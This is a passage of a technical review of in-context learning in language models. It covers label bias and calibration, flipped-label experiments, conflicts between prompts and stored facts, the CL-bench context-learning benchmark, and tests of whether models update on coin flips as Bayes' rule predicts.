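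With eight demonstrations in alternating order, Llama 3 answered "strong" rather than "weak" 59% of the time, fairly close to the correct 50%. When the labels were "kind" and "cruel", it answered "kind" 99% of the time. Guo and Yuan call this label collapse, meaning that the model gives the same answer whatever the query. It is easy to miss on a balanced two-label test, because a collapsed model scores about 50%, as a model that guesses would.

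Common token bias explains these failures poorly. Where one label word was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other, the model collapsed towards the more frequent word in only 7 of 14 cases. The label the model favoured with no demonstrations in the prompt was a better predictor, matching the direction of collapse in 33 of 45 cases.

Contextual calibration restored balance in 16 of 45 collapsed conditions. Batch calibration, which divides by the model's average output over the real test inputs, restored it in all 45 and recovered accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the answers were balanced but still unrelated to the queries, so the bias had not been masking correct answers. The balanced test sets also favoured batch calibration. If 90% of a user's emails really were spam, dividing by the average output would remove useful information along with the bias.

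When a label has several tokens, its score depends on its length as well as its meaning. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes calibrating the whole label instead of a single token. In multiple-choice questions, the labels are usually letters, and a model may favour one position among the options. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this bias is generally worse in models with fewer than 32 billion weights and shrinks when models reason before answering. Using each letter equally often in the demonstrations may make the bias worse in models with fewer than a trillion weights.

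### When every label is the same

Imbalance is most extreme when every demonstration in the prompt has the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested this on six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights. The main task was to name an animal from a short description, such as "barks, fetches sticks". When all eight demonstrations carried the label "cat" and the query described a dog, the models preferred "dog" to "cat" at most 12% of the time.

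With balanced labels, accuracy on the same queries ranged from 51% to 86%. The three smallest models scored only 51 to 56%, and their results varied widely between runs, so they had little reliable accuracy to lose. Qwen3-8B showed the clearest drop, from 86% to zero. It still scored 42% when one of the eight labels was "dog", which fits Reif and Schwartz's finding that imbalance matters mainly at the extreme.

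To find where the labels take effect, Liu used activation patching, which copies internal signals from one run of a model into another. Liu took the signals from a run of Pythia-1B on the same query with balanced labels. Copying the attention output at the last position in three of the model's 16 layers raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 in the balanced run. On average, a set of three layers closed only 18% of the gap. In Llama-3.2-1B, the effect was spread across more layers, and it took five to close 89% of the gap.

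This shows that signals in those layers are enough to restore the answer, but not that fixation depends on a few heads. Disabling the attention heads that most favoured the wrong label did not reduce fixation, and it lowered accuracy with balanced labels.

Contextual calibration raised Pythia-1B's accuracy on the animal task from zero to 60%, close to the 56% it scored with balanced labels. Calibration had therefore restored the model's normal accuracy, although Liu counts the remaining 40 points of error as fixation that calibration cannot remove. A negation task is better evidence that fixation can persist, since accuracy stayed at zero after calibration. On an arithmetic task, calibration raised accuracy from zero to 100%.

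Instruction-tuned models also fixated when they received the prompt as plain text. Their accuracy was 52 to 87 points lower when all the labels were the same than when the labels were balanced. Chat templates, the fixed markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, reduced the gap to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With a chat template, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better when all the labels were the same. Two models are too few to say what chat templates do in general.

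### Does fixation refute the Bayesian account?

Liu concedes that a Bayesian learner would also repeat identical labels, since they are strong evidence for a task with a constant answer. The argument against the Bayesian account therefore rests on a second experiment, in which the labels varied among five nonsense words ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb"). The four models tested gave these words a combined 42 to 67% of the next-token probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that such labels fit no coherent concept, so a Bayesian learner should ignore them and return to sensible answers. In Liu's view, the model instead treats the labels it has seen as a complete list of permitted answers.

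However, a Bayesian learner could also infer that answers come from a list of arbitrary words. In one standard model of an unknown list, the probability that the next item is one already seen is

$$\frac{n}{n + \alpha}$$

where *n* is the number of items so far and α measures how readily new ones appear. With eight labels and α = 8, the words already shown get 50%, within the range Liu measured. The other half is spread over the rest of the vocabulary, so any single unseen word, such as "dog", gets very little. If all eight labels are identical, the learner should infer a smaller α. With α = 0.5, the repeated word gets 94%, and Liu found over 92% when every label was "foo". These values of α are chosen to fit, so the calculation shows only that the results are compatible with Bayesian inference.

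The figure of 0.2% may also mean only that the nonsense labels failed to raise the probability of "dog", not that they suppressed it. In a version of the task with four animals, the three models tested gave the right word a probability of 0.2% or less when there were no demonstrations. A base model is unlikely to predict a one-word animal name until the prompt shows that format.

Some of Liu's own results conflict with the idea of a complete list. With nonsense labels, 33 to 58% of the probability went to words outside the list. In the four-animal version, some prompts used only "cat", "bird" and "fish" as labels. When the query described a dog, Llama-3.2-1B still gave "dog" a probability of 0.345 and Qwen3-8B gave it 0.409, compared with 0.563 and 0.820 when the prompt included all four labels. Leaving out a label made it less likely but did not rule it out, as we would expect if these models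 had inferred that the answers were animal names.

Liu also points to the order of processing in Llama-3.2-1B. The middle layers favoured the right animal almost every time, even when all the labels were wrong for the query, and the upper layers then reversed this. Liu argues that no Bayesian calculation would find the right answer and then discard it. But the theory of Xie and colleagues describes a model's final predictions, not the steps that lead to them. A network could first identify the animal and then apply whatever labelling rule it had inferred, even one that ignores the animal, such as "always answer cat".

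### One demonstration can move the threshold

Even a single demonstration can change how likely a model is to give each answer. Tan and colleagues measured how surprising a new demonstration's label was by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given it. A label with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of 2.30. On four two-label tasks, more surprising labels shifted the model's general expectations further towards the label shown. Tan and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, although another kind of error-driven rule could produce the same pattern.

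In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) varied the label of a single natural language inference demonstration among entailment, contradiction and neutral. They measured the smallest share of a model's answers that would have to change for each label to appear as often as it should.

| Demonstration | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 1.4% |
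| Entailment | 27.8% | 6.2% |
| Contradiction | 32.0% | 7.4% |
| Neutral | 60.7% | 12.2% |

Adding a demonstration made the balance worse whatever its label, and "neutral" worsened it most. The measure doesn't show which answer the models overused, so these figures alone are not evidence of majority label bias. The effect also varied by model. Dikaios and colleagues found that the label had no significant effect in Mistral 7B, while Llama 3.1 8B gave its best results on all three of their datasets after one entailment example.

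Balanced demonstrations can shift the threshold too. In *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) asked models to separate Turkish multiword expressions like "give inspiration", which means "inspire", from literal uses like "give a pen". Their smallest prompt with demonstrations contained one example of each kind for every verb. They tested the models on 49 sentences with a multiword expression and 98 without.

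| Model | Expressions found: no examples | Expressions found: with examples | False alarms: no examples | False alarms: with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 49 | 43 of 49 | 3 of 98 | 61 of 98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 49 | 41 of 49 | 3 of 98 | 18 of 98 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 6 of 49 | 24 of 49 | 11 of 98 | 2 of 98 |

With the examples, Llama 3.1 went from almost never reporting an expression to reporting one in most sentences, so much of its apparent gain came from a lower threshold. With the same examples, Qwen 2.5 found more expressions and raised fewer false alarms. A change of threshold alone can't produce both improvements, so the examples helped Qwen 2.5 tell the two kinds of sentence apart.

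## When the prompt contradicts what a model already believes, which wins?

A shift in threshold can push a model towards one label, but it can't make the model call good reviews negative and bad reviews positive at the same time. Following flipped labels requires both. The model's prior and the demonstrations point to opposite answers for every query, so its answers show which one it followed.

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this test on five model families: GPT-3, InstructGPT, Codex, PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations per class, and they used 100 test items from each dataset. They flipped a growing share of the demonstrations' labels, from none to all, but always scored answers against the true labels.

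### Why a score below 50% shows learning

On a balanced two-label task, a model that ignores the flipped labels keeps its usual score, and a model that guesses scores about 50%. A model that has learned the reversed rule scores below 50%, because every answer that follows the demonstrations counts as wrong. If its usual accuracy is 80%, reversing every answer would lower it to 20%.

When all the labels in the prompt were flipped, small models lost only a little accuracy and often stayed above 50%. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so more than three quarters of its answers matched the flipped labels. Reversing all its original answers would have lowered its accuracy to 9.7%. Chance can't explain a score of 22.5%, because a model that guessed would average about 50% over six datasets of 100 items each, with a standard error of about 2 points.

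Wei and colleagues conclude that models gain the ability to override a prior as they get larger. Their best evidence is the PaLM family, whose models of 8, 62 and 540 billion weights were trained on the same data and differ only in size. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell below chance. GPT-3 fits the conclusion less well, because its largest model has 175 billion weights but its accuracy fell only to about 50%. Wei and colleagues class it as "small" because it behaves like the smaller models, which makes the claim about size partly circular. OpenAI had also not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so differences in training could explain some of the results.

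A small model might fail to follow flipped labels because its prior is too strong or because it can't infer the rule. Unrelated labels help to separate these explanations because they don't contradict the prior. When Wei and colleagues replaced the natural labels with "foo" and "bar", small models still lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a textual entailment task, the two smaller PaLM models were near chance and the largest was well above it. Difficulty inferring the rule is therefore at least part of the problem, which agrees with what Pan and colleagues found using abstract labels.

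### Slower learning and lower confidence

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, dispute both of these claims. They argue that small models do change their predictions in response to flipped labels, and that large models never fully override the prior. They tested LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and measured performance at every number of demonstrations that would fit in the prompt. They scored answers against the flipped labels, so accuracy above chance here indicates learning.

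A contrary prior slowed learning but did not prevent it. Accuracy on flipped labels rose well above chance, though the models learned them more slowly than arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B", and learned ordinary labels fastest. Which letter stood for "positive" made little difference, as we would expect if the models had no prior preference between the letters.

A gap in confidence remained even where accuracy was good. Kossen and colleagues measured it with entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the labels:

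$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

With the longest prompts, the entropy of Llama 2 70B's predictions on film reviews was 0.17 higher with flipped labels than with ordinary ones. With natural logarithms, that is about the difference between giving one of two labels a probability of 95% and giving it 88%. On a news task with four topics, the gap was 1.00, and entropy there can range from 0 to 1.39.

The curves levelled off before the prompts were full, so Kossen and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations would be unlikely to close the gap. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first, but the benefit disappeared as the number of demonstrations grew.

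Some prompts also switched partway through from correct labels to flipped ones, some did the reverse, and others alternated between the two. After equal numbers of correct and flipped labels, the models favoured whichever rule they had seen more recently, whereas a learner that gave every demonstration the same weight would make the same predictions in all three cases. A few contrary examples near the query can therefore influence the prediction more than the same examples placed earlier.

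### What hundreds of demonstrations can add

Newer models can take hundreds of demonstrations in a prompt, and using that many is called many-shot prompting. The extra demonstrations provide more evidence against the model's prior, but they help only if the model can use that evidence.

In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) repeated a test that Agarwal and colleagues had proposed in their 2024 work on many-shot prompting. The model must track the parity of a string of 20 zeros and ones, writing "Even" or "Odd" for each digit. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved with more demonstrations, getting about 20% of the sequences entirely right with 100. Gemma-2 27B struggled to reach 2% even with 300. When the researchers instead fine-tuned Gemma-2 27B on about 100 examples, it got every sequence right, so the examples contained enough information,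 but the model couldn't extract it from the prompt.

Results on 23 difficult reasoning tasks also varied by model. Gemma-2 27B averaged 64.6% with 30 examples to draw on and 64.2% with about 150, while Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 72.8% to 76.6%.

The demonstrations in these tasks don't contradict a strong prior, so the tasks measure how much a model can learn from a long prompt, not whether it would eventually close the gap that Kossen and colleagues found. Bornschein and colleagues did flip the labels of one navigation task, but they fine-tuned the models on the flipped examples. Adding an instruction to reverse every answer considerably improved those models' accuracy.

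### Why larger models might follow noisy labels

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, looked for an explanation in the same kind of linear attention layer that Lu and colleagues analysed. They limited the layer's matrix to a rank of *r*, meaning that it can use only *r* independent directions of the input, and let a higher rank stand for a larger model. The best layer of rank *r* keeps the *r* directions in which the inputs vary most and ignores the others. After long prompts in training, its error on a new prompt with *M* demonstrations is approximately

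$$\text{error} \approx R + \frac{1}{M}\left[(r+1)S + rR + r\sigma^2\right]$$

where *S* is the strength of the signal in the directions the layer keeps, *R* is the strength of the signal in those it ignores, and σ² is the variance of the label noise. A larger model misses less of the signal, so *R* shrinks. But it also has more quantities to estimate from the same *M* demonstrations, and each estimate picks up some noise.

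If the whole signal lies in the first four directions, with *S* = 1 and *M* = 16, a layer of rank 4 has an error of 0.31 without label noise and 0.56 with noise of variance 1. For a layer of rank 12, the error rises from 0.81 to 1.56. The same noise adds three times as much error to the larger layer because that layer also uses eight directions that contain no signal.

Shi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a nonlinear network on a parity task, using the number of attention heads as the measure of size. If 2 of 8 features matter, the squared magnitude of the noise reaching the output is half as large in the smaller network as in the larger one.

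They then flipped labels in prompts for Llama models with 3 to 70 billion weights. As in the earlier experiments, accuracy fell further in larger models. They also inserted irrelevant sentences into film reviews and compared attention in the last layer. Llama 2 13B attended mainly to the original review, while Llama 2 70B attended to both the review and the inserted sentences, as we would expect from the theory.

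However, while Shi and colleagues offer a reason why random labels would pull a large model's accuracy towards 50%, they do not explain why consistently flipped labels would take it below 50%. Consistently flipped labels follow a rule exactly, so sensitivity to noise does not account for their effect. In the regression model, a task and its exact reverse are equally common in training, so the model has no prior preference between them. If every label changes sign, the prediction changes sign too, whatever the rank. In the parity model, the attention heads come in pairs with opposite weights, so reversing every label has no effect on the answer at either size.

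### An override rate that could only be zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, comes to a stronger conclusion about small models, namely that they cannot learn flipped labels from a few demonstrations at all. The study covers eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights and eight classification tasks, with at most eight demonstrations. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition, defined as

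$$P(\text{answer} = \text{true label} \;\text{ and }\; \text{answer} = \text{flipped label})$$

But the flipped label is never the true label, because the two-label tasks swap the labels and the tasks with three or four labels replace each label with the next in a cycle. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped rule perfectly. We therefore can't use it to tell whether the models learned that rule.

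The accuracy figures are more informative. These are the results for film reviews, scored against the true labels:

| Model | 8 correct labels | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 91.9% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 91.8% | 87.3% | 87.0% | 80.7% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 84.2% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 66.9% |
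| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.1% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |

With eight flipped demonstrations, the Llama base model followed the flipped labels in 62.6% of its valid answers, which counts as partly learning the reversed rule by Wei and colleagues' standard. Most of the other models still followed their prior more often than the flipped labels, although several lost accuracy quickly between four and eight demonstrations. Within the Gemma family, size doesn't predict how strongly a model resisted the flipped labels, and the 4-billion-weight model resisted most.

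Two features of Krishna Kumar's set-up also favoured the prior. Every prompt opened with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment, which contradicts the flipped labels, and included at most eight demonstrations, compared with 32 in the two-label prompts that Wei and colleagues used. Wang, Tse and Zhu found some learning of flipped labels even in models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. Krishna Kumar's results support a narrower claim, that eight demonstrations are rarely enough to make a small model reverse familiar labels.

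### A false sentence against a stored fact

A prompt can also contradict a model by stating something false. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this on five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. It put a false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", before a question about the same fact. The questions covered 450 subjects, from obscure to famous.

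When the prompt contained only the false sentence and the question, Claude gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. In another version, the model's own earlier answer came before the false sentence, which was presented as a new source that disagreed. Claude then followed the sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. These rates are still somewhat higher than the 77.5% at which text-davinci-002 followed flipped labels. A false sentence is probably easier to follow than flipped labels because it contains the answer, so the model only has to copy a name instead of inferring a reversed rule from many examples.

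Once a model had committed to an answer, the popularity of the subject predicted how far it would resist. Jeripity Venkata used monthly Wikipedia page views to measure popularity and fitted

$$\log\left(\text{odds of following the sentence}\right) = a + \beta \log(\text{views} + 1)$$

The slope β was between −0.38 and −0.50 in all five models. For Claude, β was −0.39, so ten times as many views multiply the odds of following the false sentence by about 0.41. If Claude followed it 90% of the time for one subject, we would expect about 79% for a subject ten times as popular. Llama's rate fell the most, from 84.6% for the least popular third of subjects to 53.8% for the most popular third. Some of this effect may reflect ignorance of obscure subjects rather than weak belief, since a model with no stored answer has little that conflicts with the false sentence.

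In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) examined this possibility more closely by testing 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral families, mainly on 47,299 prompts that gave a country the wrong capital and then asked for the right one. They also measured how often each model answered correctly without the false statement. Small models rarely gave the stored answer to questions about book authors, but many of them couldn't name the author even without a false statement in the prompt.

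Larger models relied more on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the rate of memorised answers across six kinds of fact. With flipped labels, larger models instead followed the prompt more. The results differ partly because larger models remember more facts. The correlation was about 0.8 for book authors, which small models often didn't know, but only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, which most models knew. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Even a small model can copy a city's name from the prompt, so extra size mainly strengthens the competing memory. A reversed labelling rule is hard to infer, so extra size also helps the model follow the prompt.

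A fact's frequency was a less reliable predictor than Jeripity Venkata's results suggest. In 17 of the 31 models, the model gave clearly more memorised answers for countries mentioned more often, but this effect vanished in the largest model, Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly, although their measure of frequency may also poorly match the model's training data.

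The form of the contradiction matters too. Expanding the false statement into a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the false answer in every model tested, by a median of 0.19. Longpre and colleagues had earlier swapped a name in a passage and found that models kept their stored answer about 47% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to other details in the passage that still fitted the original name.

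Unrelated text had less predictable effects. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised one Pythia model's rate of false answers from 29% to 93%, but such text often lowered the rate in Qwen3 and Ministral models.

The wording of the question could outweigh all of these factors. In Qwen3-14B, the share of memorised answers differed by 95 percentage points between a plain question and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, models followed the false sentence almost every time when told to use only the document, and 6 to 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. It is therefore hard to interpret a single figure for how much a model relies on its context without the exact prompt.

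### Learning new rules from a document

Real documents often contain facts and rules that a model has never seen, and some of these contradict what it knows. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to test whether models can learn from such documents. It has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, and experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. Some contexts describe invented things, such as the laws of a fictional country or a new programming language. Others alter real events and definitions, or use specialised material that is unlikely to appear in training data.

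In the original tests, published in February 2026, ten models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the context, the solving rate was below 1%, so the tasks depend on the document.

The scoring makes these figures look worse than the answers were. A task has on average 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, and a response must pass all of them to count. If a model passed each criterion independently with probability *p*, it would solve a typical task with probability

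$$p^{16.6}$$

A *p* of about 0.92 would then give a solving rate of only 23.7%. Real criteria are not independent and their number varies, but the calculation shows how a response can meet most criteria and still score zero. *ContextGuard* (2026) describes the same problem, where a model follows the main line of reasoning but misses a few scattered requirements.

One task used the manual of an invented drone delivery system. The user demanded that the model launch a drone using a function that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused and offered a safe alternative, but it left out the required request for airspace permission and never entered the drone's number or destination. It passed two of the four criteria.

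Among GPT-5.1's failed solutions, 55.3% ignored something in the context, 61.5% misapplied something in it and 35.3% broke a formatting instruction, and many did more than one of these. Stronger models ignored less of the context but misapplied it about as often as weaker ones. Dou and colleagues did not measure how many of these errors came from prior beliefs. A model might ignore a rule because it already believes something else or because it lost track of the rule in a long text. They could separate these causes by testing models on pairs of otherwise identical documents, where one contradicts common knowledge and the other uses invented names.

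Several of their results point to difficulties other than the models' prior beliefs. Solving rates fell as inputs became longer, and were about 6 points lower on tasks that required discovering a pattern in data or reasoning within a simulated environment than on tasks that required applying rules given in the text. Even within law, models did much better at finding and applying explicit provisions than at giving advice on a complicated case. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

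*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the required items to the prompt, most of them to explicit statements, and found only 0.4% that could not be derived from it, so missing information is not a major cause of failure. Twelve methods meant to help models use their context brought limited gains over giving them the full text.

Two later scores on CL-bench are slightly above and slightly below GPT-5.1's. Wizwand's *SOTA Task-solving benchmarks and papers with code* lists 25.8% for the Ctx2Skill method in spring 2026, and LLM Stats' *CL-bench* page lists 20.5% for MiniMax M3 in June. Checking answers against the requirements can help a smaller model considerably. The self-auditing method from *ContextGuard* raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 10.4% to 15.8%, according to Wizwand's *Context Learning Task-Solving on CL-Bench*.

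All of these scores date from the first half of 2026, so they are weak evidence about models released since. Results on a related benchmark suggest that newer models have improved. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which is also strictly graded, tests whether models can follow long sets of instructions. The best models scored just under 22% when it was released in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 then reached 36.2%.

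## Do models weigh examples against prior beliefs as Bayes' rule says?

Tests with flipped labels or false statements show whether a model follows the prompt or its prior when the two conflict, but not whether it gives each the right weight. Flips of a biased coin can test this, because Bayes' rule gives the correct probability of heads for any stated prior and set of past flips. The past flips serve as the demonstrations, and the next flip is the query.

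### Bad priors and bad updating

We can describe a prior about a coin as a number of imaginary flips. If the prior is worth *a* heads and *b* tails, then after *t* real flips with *h* heads, the probability that the next flip is heads is

$$\frac{a + h}{a + b + t}$$

A flat prior, which treats every bias as equally likely, has *a* = *b* = 1, so the formula becomes (1 + *h*)/(2 + *t*). Eight heads in ten flips then give 9/12 = 0.75. With a strong prior worth 50 heads and 50 tails, the same flips give 58/110 = 0.53. Both answers follow Bayes' rule, so a prediction of 0.53 does not by itself show that a model updated badly.

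With more flips, we can tell the two apart. The last column below shows a learner that has a flat prior but updates incorrectly, moving only half as far from 0.5 as it should.

| Heads / flips | Flat prior | Strong prior | Flat prior, faulty updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 10 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 80 / 100 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 800 / 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

A strong prior and faulty updating give the same answer after 100 flips, but after 1,000 the prior has lost most of its influence, while the error from faulty updating remains.

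### A bias towards heads and a short memory

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested open models including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B, along with Pythia models of up to 12 billion weights. With no flips in the prompt, every model they compared favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias hardly helped the base models, which still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%. Including example flips in the prompt worked better. Three flips brought Llama 3.1 8B clearly closer to the true bias, although 100 did not close the gap. Larger Pythia models had no clear advantage over smaller ones.

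Gupta and colleagues studied the updating itself with sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. They fitted a Bayesian learner with a fading memory to each model's predictions. Before adding a new flip, this learner multiplies its counts of heads and tails by a discount γ. If γ is 1, all flips count equally. If γ is lower, the total count settles at 1/(1 − γ), which is effectively the number of flips in the learner's memory.

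| Base model | Best-fit γ | Flips effectively remembered |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE 7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the error comes from poor priors rather than faulty updating, but their own fits don't support this well for long sequences. A learner that discounts old flips also discounts its prior, and with γ = 0.88 the prior keeps only 0.2% of its weight after 50 flips. With γ = 0.33, the latest flip supplies two thirds of the evidence, so the estimate never settles. Discounting old flips is not necessarily a mistake here, though, because the coin did change, and a Bayesian who thought coins might change would do the same.

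Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found the same discounting with dice and with numbers drawn from a bell curve. The models' deviation from the best-fitting forgetful learner was typically under 13% of the total error. The rest was that learner's own error, some of which even a perfect learner would make because it can't know the die in advance or foresee the change. This means the forgetful learner describes the models well, but their updating may still be far from ideal.

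### Larger models can overreact

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) compared models with a stricter standard, that of a learner with a flat prior and perfect memory. They tested Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. Each message in the conversation gave one flip, and the prompt also stated the running totals, so the models did not have to count.

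The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. Smaller models tended to stay too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. The average error of Llama 3 8B ranged from 6.6 to 24.9 percentage points, depending on the coin. For Qwen2.5 3B, the average over all three coins was 26.4 points. Always predicting 50% would have given an error of only about 17 points, so staying too close to 50% can't have been Qwen's only problem. Qwen's error fell to 15.3 points with ten flips in each message, and to 18.2 with all 100 in one message.

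Samanta and colleagues call the agreement with Bayes' rule that Gupta and colleagues reported "highly circumstantial", but the two sets of results conflict less than this suggests. In both, models moved towards the evidence but kept substantial errors. Gupta and colleagues let each model have its own memory length, which makes a good fit easier, and they tested no model as large as those that overreacted most clearly in BayesBench. Their conclusion about poor priors doesn't extend to that overreaction, because the formula above always puts the prediction between the prior's average and the observed share of heads. It can't overshoot towards heads on one coin and towards tails on another.

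A second BayesBench task separates inferring a hidden fact from using it. Models read a user's film ratings, identified which of four types the user belonged to, and predicted the user's rating of another film. Scores run from 0, a perfect match with the Bayesian answer, to 100, the worst possible. Llama 3's score for the user type improved from 61 at 3 billion weights to 45 at 70 billion, but its score for the predicted rating worsened from 28 to 53. Some gap is expected because the Bayesian reference had more detailed information about each type than the models did, but this doesn't explain why the gap for predicted ratings grew with model size.

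*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) also reports that larger models follow Bayes' rule more consistently when they update on evidence, with a correlation of 0.906 between consistency and the logarithm of model size. But every model tested changed its probabilities too little, so whether large models overreact or underreact to evidence seems to depend on the task.

### A test that holds for any prior over coins

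The coin experiments so far compare a model with a learner whose prior the researchers chose. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a requirement that every Bayesian must meet when the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. One such requirement is the martingale property:

$$p(z_{n+1} = \text{heads} \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = p(z_{n+k} = \text{heads} \mid z_1, \dots, z_n)$$

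Here *z*<sub>i</sub> is the *i*-th flip. After *n* flips, the forecast for the next flip must equal the forecast for any later one.

Suppose a learner with a flat prior has seen eight heads in ten flips and generates the next flip itself. With probability 0.75 it produces heads, and its forecast of heads rises to 10/13 = 0.769. Otherwise it produces tails, and the forecast falls to 9/13 = 0.692. The average is 0.75 × 0.769 + 0.25 × 0.692 = 0.75, the same as the original forecast. Flips that a learner makes up contain no new information about the coin, so on average they must not change its forecast.

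Falck and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models 50 coin flips, let each model continue the sequence many times, and checked whether the share of heads drifted. Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, more models fell outside that range. In a test with 1,000 generated flips, Llama 2 and Mistral drifted steadily towards one outcome.

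Small imperfections could produce some of these failures. If a model has a 1% chance of a slip at each flip, the chance of at least one slip is 22% over 25 flips and 63% over 100. A result on bell-curve data is harder to explain this way. The prompt specified a variance of 1 and an unknown mean. Numbers generated by a Bayesian model should vary at least that much, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the spread. In one test, GPT-3.5's numbers had a variance of only 0.71, which no prior over the mean can produce.

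Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models are not exact Bayesians, since reordering the same examples changes their predictions. They argue that we should measure how much worse this deviation makes the predictions. After 256 coin flips, the prediction loss of Qwen2.5 7B and 14B was only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per flip higher than the Bayesian predictor's. For comparison, predicting a fair coin gives a loss of one bit per flip. The models' extra loss corresponds to an average error of roughly 3 to 4 percentage points in the probability of heads.

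Both models were also tested in BayesBench, where they chose an answer in a conversation, but here they continued a plain string of symbols. The small penalty therefore applies to one favourable format, and to sequences long enough for most priors to lose their influence.

Chlon and colleagues also found that the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequency, especially after few observations. Raw frequency is a weak baseline, however, because it gives tails a probability of zero after a single head. The usual fix is to add one to each count, which gives exactly the same formula as Bayes' rule with a flat prior, so coin predictions alone can't show which of the two methods a model is using.

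### The same flips as a list and as a total

A model can give the right probability and still treat it as resting on the wrong amount of evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this amount in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion weights. They presented 64 flips either as a full list or as a total, such as 48 heads and 16 tails. They then added 16 new flips and fitted

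$$\text{new estimate} = c + a\pi + S\kappa, \qquad w = 16\,\frac{a}{S}$$

where π is the share of heads among the old flips and κ is the share among the new ones. The weight *w* is the number of new flips that the old evidence is worth. For a Bayesian whose prior is worth *w*<sub>0</sub> flips, *a* is 64/(*w*<sub>0</sub> + 80) and *S* is 16/(*w*<sub>0</sub> + 80). The prior cancels, so *w* should be 64 however strong the prior is.

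The measured weights were 20 to 53 for the list and 9 to 151 for the total, and larger models were no closer to 64. Distrust of a reported total could explain a low weight, but not a weight of 151. The weight also varied with the wording of the question. In Qwen3.5-397B, the same total had a weight of 9 flips when the model estimated the number of heads in the next hundred tosses, and 25 when it gave the probability for the next toss.

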